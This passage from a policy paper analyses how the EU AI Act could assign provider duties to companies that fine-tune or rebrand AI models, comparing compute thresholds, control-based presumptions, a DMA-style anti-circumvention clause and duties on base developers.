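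We would therefore make the link one-way. A new provider would always be a manufacturer, but a company could not defend itself against an injured person's claim by showing that it was not a provider. Hacker and Holweg accept elsewhere in the paper that a modifier may be a manufacturer without being a provider, which fits a one-way link better than a strict match.

### A presumption based on control

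Under a rebuttable presumption, the AI Office would treat a company with certain visible features as the provider unless the company proved otherwise. This would help most when the companies hold all the evidence, as they do when Basalt makes a model only for Russet.

The Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU's law on the largest digital platforms, already contains such a presumption. As the European Commission (2023) explains in a decision on Apple, a company is presumed to be a "gatekeeper" if it has either an annual EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion or a market value of at least €75 billion. One of its services must also have at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the EU. The company must supply any evidence against the presumption, and its arguments must relate directly to these figures.

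Companies can rebut the presumption. The Commission examined Apple's arguments about its messaging service, iMessage, and decided in February 2024 not to designate it. Apple also rebutted the presumption for its advertising and maps services, according to MLex's *Apple's ads and maps businesses avoid EU designation as gatekeeper services* (2026).

Control over a model is harder to express in figures, and the Platform Work Directive shows that a vague trigger can mean different things in different countries. The AI Act would need a short trigger. For example, the AI Office could presume that a company is the provider of a version of a model if it offers that version in the EU and can copy, retrain and delete its weights. The company could rebut this by showing that it had changed nothing significant, or by naming another company that chose the training data and safeguards and has the records.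 Requiring a name would prevent two companies from each claiming that the other is the provider, which could leave the model without one.

If Russet held the weights of its special model, it would have to produce the contract and the correspondence to show that Basalt had made the decisions. The same rule would apply to Apple if it controls the weights of the models it built with Google. Neither company could rely on the AI Office's lack of information.

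The presumption has two weaknesses. It would cover everyone who fine-tunes a downloaded model and offers the result, including people who changed almost nothing. Fennel could also escape it by moving to Basalt's hosted service.

### The three Safaris and the anti-circumvention clause

Under Article 13 of the DMA, as the European Commission summarises it, a company cannot avoid designation by splitting a service through "contractual, commercial, technical or any other means" to stay below the thresholds.

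Apple's web browser shows what such disputes can look like. In 2023, Apple told the Commission that Safari was three separate browsers, one each for the iPhone, iPad and Mac, and that only the iPhone version met the thresholds. It argued that people browse differently on each device and that the versions had different features, such as a sidebar that the iPhone version lacked.

The Commission rejected this on 5 September 2023. It found that people use Safari for the same purpose on every device, to reach and interact with web content. It also cited Apple's own website, which advertised the browser as "Same Safari. Different device". The iPhone version would have come under the DMA either way, so the argument mattered mainly for the iPad and the Mac.

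The Commission reached its result by looking at what Safari was for, and did not need to find that Apple had split the service to avoid the law. The case is therefore better evidence for reading a definition by its purpose than for the anti-circumvention clause.

Apple did not challenge the Safari decision in court, but it did challenge a similar finding that its five App Stores were one service. The General Court (2026), the lower of the EU's two courts, dismissed that challenge on 8 July 2026. It held that all five stores connect app developers with users, whatever the device. It also cited Article 13 as a reason the Commission may consider every relevant fact when deciding whether several services are really one. Article 13 can thus support a broad reading even without proof of an intention to avoid the law. Apple could appeal on points of law, according to the Court of Justice of the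 European Union's press release *The General Court dismisses Apple’s actions regarding its designation as a gatekeeper* (2026).

Apple did better with its operating systems. The Commission accepted that the iPhone's iOS and the iPad's iPadOS were separate because an operating system is closely tied to the device it controls. That left iPadOS below the thresholds. But the Commission opened an investigation the same day and later designated iPadOS anyway, as LexBlog's *When the Rubber Hits the Digital Road* (2025) recounts. The DMA allows this when a service is an important gateway despite its smaller numbers, so the split only delayed the designation.

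A similar clause in the AI Act could let the Commission identify the real provider even when companies divide a model's training or release between them. This would cover a group that splits a training run between four affiliates, and a shell company that releases Basalt's model. It would also give fines a clear legal basis, which the EU's general principle against abuse does not. It would not affect a company that uses prompts instead of fine-tuning or stops at 32% of the original compute, and we don't think it should.

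The AI clause would be harder to write than Article 13 of the DMA, because the Commission would also have to choose which of several companies gets the duties, not just decide how many services one company offers. For a related loophole, Williams and colleagues suggest looking for the entity with ultimate economic authority over development or deployment. That works well for a parent and its subsidiary, but not for Basalt and Russet, which each have some of that authority.

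### Adding up compute and companies

An aggregation rule deals with splitting more mechanically. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, counts a developer's revenue together with that of its affiliates. It also adds the compute used for later modifications to the compute used for the original training.

An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, shows how a gap can remain. According to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025), the bill mainly covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered models made by fine-tuning one of these with at least 3 × 10^25 operations. If the original model was below 10^26, however, the fine-tuning apparently did not count at all, so a developer could have stopped just short of the threshold and continued training under the name of fine-tuning.

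Pistillo and Villalobos propose counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original compute, whether in one run or several. They derive the figure from a published relationship between a model's training compute and its prediction error. Random variation in the error is about 1%, so they look for an improvement of 2%, which is unlikely to be chance. The compute required is

0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

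times the original, or 14.4% more, which they round up.

They designed this for a US executive order that President Trump has since revoked. If the EU used 15% as its threshold for modifiers, Fennel would reach it after spending about €5 million on computing, compared with €11 million now. But 15% marks the smallest improvement researchers can reliably detect, whereas the Commission's standard is a significant change. By the same formula, a third more compute reduces the error by about 4%, so the Commission's figure is not obviously too high as a measure of capability. The insecure-code experiment would fall below both thresholds.

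Whether a test adds up compute across companies matters more than the exact percentage it uses. Together, the four affiliates' runs in the earlier example would put the group far above either threshold. Adding up compute is more difficult when the companies are unrelated. If two companies each added 30%, the second would take the total past one third and become the provider, even though it had done no more than the first and might know nothing about the first company's data. We would add up compute automatically within a corporate group, and otherwise only where the companies had a common plan.

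According to Hacker and Holweg, the Commission's preliminary proposal included a further aggregation rule, which made a modifier a provider if its compute took the combined total past 10^25 FLOP for the first time. The section on modifiers in the final guidelines has no such rule. Restoring it would settle cases like Cursor's Composer, where the general rules on counting compute support the same result but leave room for argument.

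Pistillo and Villalobos also want regulators to adjust for distillation, by assuming that it can reduce the compute needed by up to a factor of ten. Multiplying the 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP used by the student model in the earlier example by ten gives 4.6 × 10^25, well above the threshold for presumed systemic risk. A phone-sized model with 3 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens would reach only 1.8 × 10^24 after the same multiplication. The multiplier therefore separates large students from small ones, while counting all of the parent's training compute would not. But ten is the upper end of their estimate. In one experiment they cite, the best distilled models cut compute by 60%, a factor of 2.5, which would put the larger student only just above the threshold.

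The proposal to count the compute a model uses to answer questions seems less practical to us, because a developer usually doesn't know during training how long its customers will let the model work on each answer.

### Duties on base developers

Lawmakers could also make base developers responsible for preventing dangerous modifications, so that less depends on who counts as a provider. Williams and colleagues describe several possible duties:

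- testing in advance how modifications could make the model more dangerous;
- monitoring fine-tuning through the API and withdrawing access from customers who, for example, train on data about chemical or biological weapons;
- blocking or checking fine-tuning above a limit, such as 10% of the original compute;
- screening customers before allowing certain modifications;
- leaving a safety margin for changes that customers are likely to make;
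- telling customers which modifications are unsafe.

Some developers already do several of these things. Basalt could do them for customers of its hosted service, because it runs the training and can test the result before releasing it. If regulators treated voluntary monitoring as evidence of responsibility, Basalt would have a reason not to monitor. A legal duty would also remove that incentive, because Basalt would have to monitor anyway.

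Most of these duties don't work once somebody has downloaded the weights. Basalt cannot see what Fennel does with its licensed copy, and a developer that publishes its weights has no customers to screen. Even on a hosted service, customers may hide what they are training the model to do. Strict duties could also lead Basalt to ban useful modifications or store large amounts of its customers' private data. If the duties applied only to the company that trained the model, that company could set up a subsidiary to do the forbidden fine-tuning.

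Williams and colleagues therefore expect that some modifiers will eventually need duties of their own. They sketch a narrow test that applies only if the original model is already regulated. A modifier then comes under the rules if it knowingly made significant changes to the safeguards, or had other reasons to believe that its change could create an unacceptable risk. It would have to register and show either that the risk is acceptable or that it has reduced the risk, for instance by adding new safeguards.

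### Four companies under each design

The table covers only the role of model provider. Indigo remains the provider of a high-risk system under every design. The last column shows the present rule with an anti-circumvention clause added.

| Company | Present rule | Hybrid test | Presumption from control | Anti-circumvention clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fennel, ordinary fine-tuning | No | No, if the scan finds no major risk | Yes, unless it shows that little changed | No |
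| Fennel, after weakening the safeguards | Probably not | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| Fennel, if it split a very large training run between affiliates | Probably yes, but no express rule | Only if each run counts together or the scan finds a major risk | Yes, for whichever affiliate controls the final weights | Yes, for the group |
| Willow, writing assistant | No | No, unless its instructions create a major risk | No | No |
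| Indigo, recruiting tool | No | Normally no | No | No |
| Russet, reselling the model as "Russet AI" | No | Yes, by analogy with high-risk systems | No | No |
| Russet, selling a model made only for it | Depends on whether Basalt worked on its behalf | Probably yes, because of the name | Depends on who controls the weights | As now, unless the two divided the roles to avoid the duties |

The designs give the same results for Willow and Indigo, which don't touch the weights. The results differ most for Fennel. The hybrid test separates harmless fine-tuning from dangerous fine-tuning, as a rule about risk should. The presumption initially treats both the same way, so Fennel has to prove that its fine-tuning is harmless.

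A separate proposal by Hacker and Holweg would settle Russet's case. They would extend the branding rule for high-risk systems to models, because a brand creates trust. In their example, a firm that calls its tool "PromptCompany-GPT" becomes a model provider, but one that chooses a fantasy name such as "UnicornGPT" does not. They consider this fair because the rule is clear and easy to avoid. We disagree, because Russet would have to either document training it knows nothing about or change a label and leave everything else as it was. Willow could have the same problem if its assistant's name suggested that Willow had helped build the model.

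### The case for bright lines

People who defend simple thresholds often accept that these thresholds are crude. They argue that a cruder rule may still work better once companies and officials have to apply it.

Before it trains a model, a company should be able to find out whether it will have duties backed by large fines. Under the one-third threshold, Fennel can find out by dividing two numbers. Under the hybrid test, it has to judge whether a risk is "major", and the AI Office may disagree after an accident has made that risk look obvious. The problem would be worst for careful companies, because their own scans would provide the evidence against them.

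The EU could partly answer this objection by deciding whether a company is a provider separately from whether to fine it. If a company had documented a reasonable scan in good faith, the AI Office could give it a provider's duties from then on without fining it for the past. This would protect Fennel from an unexpected fine, but Fennel still couldn't be sure in advance whether it would have to carry out those duties.

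The burden on small firms and open-source developers is a stronger objection. Pistillo and Villalobos report that Hugging Face hosted more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models at the end of 2024. If each scan took one working day, scanning them all would occupy more than 350 people for a year, and most scans would find nothing. Many of these developers are volunteers who would stop publishing. Williams and colleagues warn that such burdens fall disproportionately on small companies and could concentrate the market. That would benefit the largest developers, whom the rule is meant to make more accountable.

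Hacker and Holweg would give small firms templates and a simplified procedure, but the firms would still have to scan every modification. The narrow test that Williams and colleagues propose is better. If the EU applied it only to models with systemic risk, anyone who fine-tuned a smaller model could stop after confirming that the model isn't in that category.

Defenders of bright lines also point out that a company that modifies a model may be unable to meet a provider's duties. It may not know how the base developer trained the model or which safeguards the developer added, and if it modifies the model through a hosted service, it cannot inspect the weights. The defenders argue that treating such a company as a provider would add paperwork without improving safety.

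This objection is correct about documenting the original training, but the EU already limits a modifier's documentation to its own changes. Testing is also easier than it sounds, because Fennel can put the same questions to both models and compare the answers without Basalt's records. But Fennel needs Basalt's help to judge whether a change undermines the original safety case, the structured argument that the model is safe enough. A duty on modifiers should therefore come with a duty on base developers to share the information needed for that judgment. There is no good solution for an integrator that brings in a model whose developer has excluded Europe and will not cooperate.

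The regulator's capacity is limited too. The AI Office's small evaluation unit could not read thousands of scans, and if nobody checks compliance, companies that ignore the rule gain an advantage over those that follow it. Williams and colleagues add that there may not be enough experts to write good safety cases if many more companies need them.

However, someone also has to check a compute threshold, and the evidence is in private training logs. Anyone with access to a model, including outside researchers and competitors, can test how it behaves. A small regulator might find it easier to prove that a public model has lost its safeguards than to prove that its developer used 35% of the original compute instead of 32%. The objection is therefore much stronger against requiring a scan from everyone than against a test that the AI Office applies to a few suspicious models.

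Finally, there is little proof so far that modifiers cause much harm. Williams and colleagues found verifiable examples "surprisingly scarce" in early 2025, perhaps because injuries are hard to trace to a particular modification. Hacker and Holweg also concede that the legislature, by limiting Article 25 to high-risk systems, seems to have wanted model duties to fall mainly on original developers. These are good reasons not to extend the duties to all fine-tuners, but weaker reasons to ignore a company that deliberately removes safeguards from one of the most capable models.

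### Which designs survive

We would keep the one-third threshold as the ordinary rule and add an anti-circumvention clause that counts a corporate group as one company. This follows Weisbach's argument that a vague backstop lets the main rule stay simple. The Commission could revise its guidelines to add up compute within a group, but the clause needs legislation to support fines.

The hybrid test should be kept, but only for models with systemic risk, and only when the modifier has knowingly weakened the safeguards or has another specific reason to expect serious harm. Such a modifier should have to register, compare its version with the original and deal with any new dangers. The Commission could start by stating in its guidelines that removing safeguards from such a model can be a significant change even if it takes far less than one third of the original model's training compute.

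The presumption based on control is too broad for ordinary fine-tuning, but we think it is the best design for custom models. When two companies build a model together and both deny being the provider, they have the evidence and should have to produce it. Duties on base developers are worth having for hosted services, where Basalt can see and stop a dangerous modification.

We are least sure what to do about open models. If someone removes the safeguards from a downloaded model and posts the result anonymously, that person may be the provider under the hybrid test, but the AI Office would first have to find them. It could ask the platform to take the model down, though there may already be copies elsewhere. For the most capable open models, the more useful decision comes earlier, when the base developer tests what people could do with the weights and decides whether to publish them.
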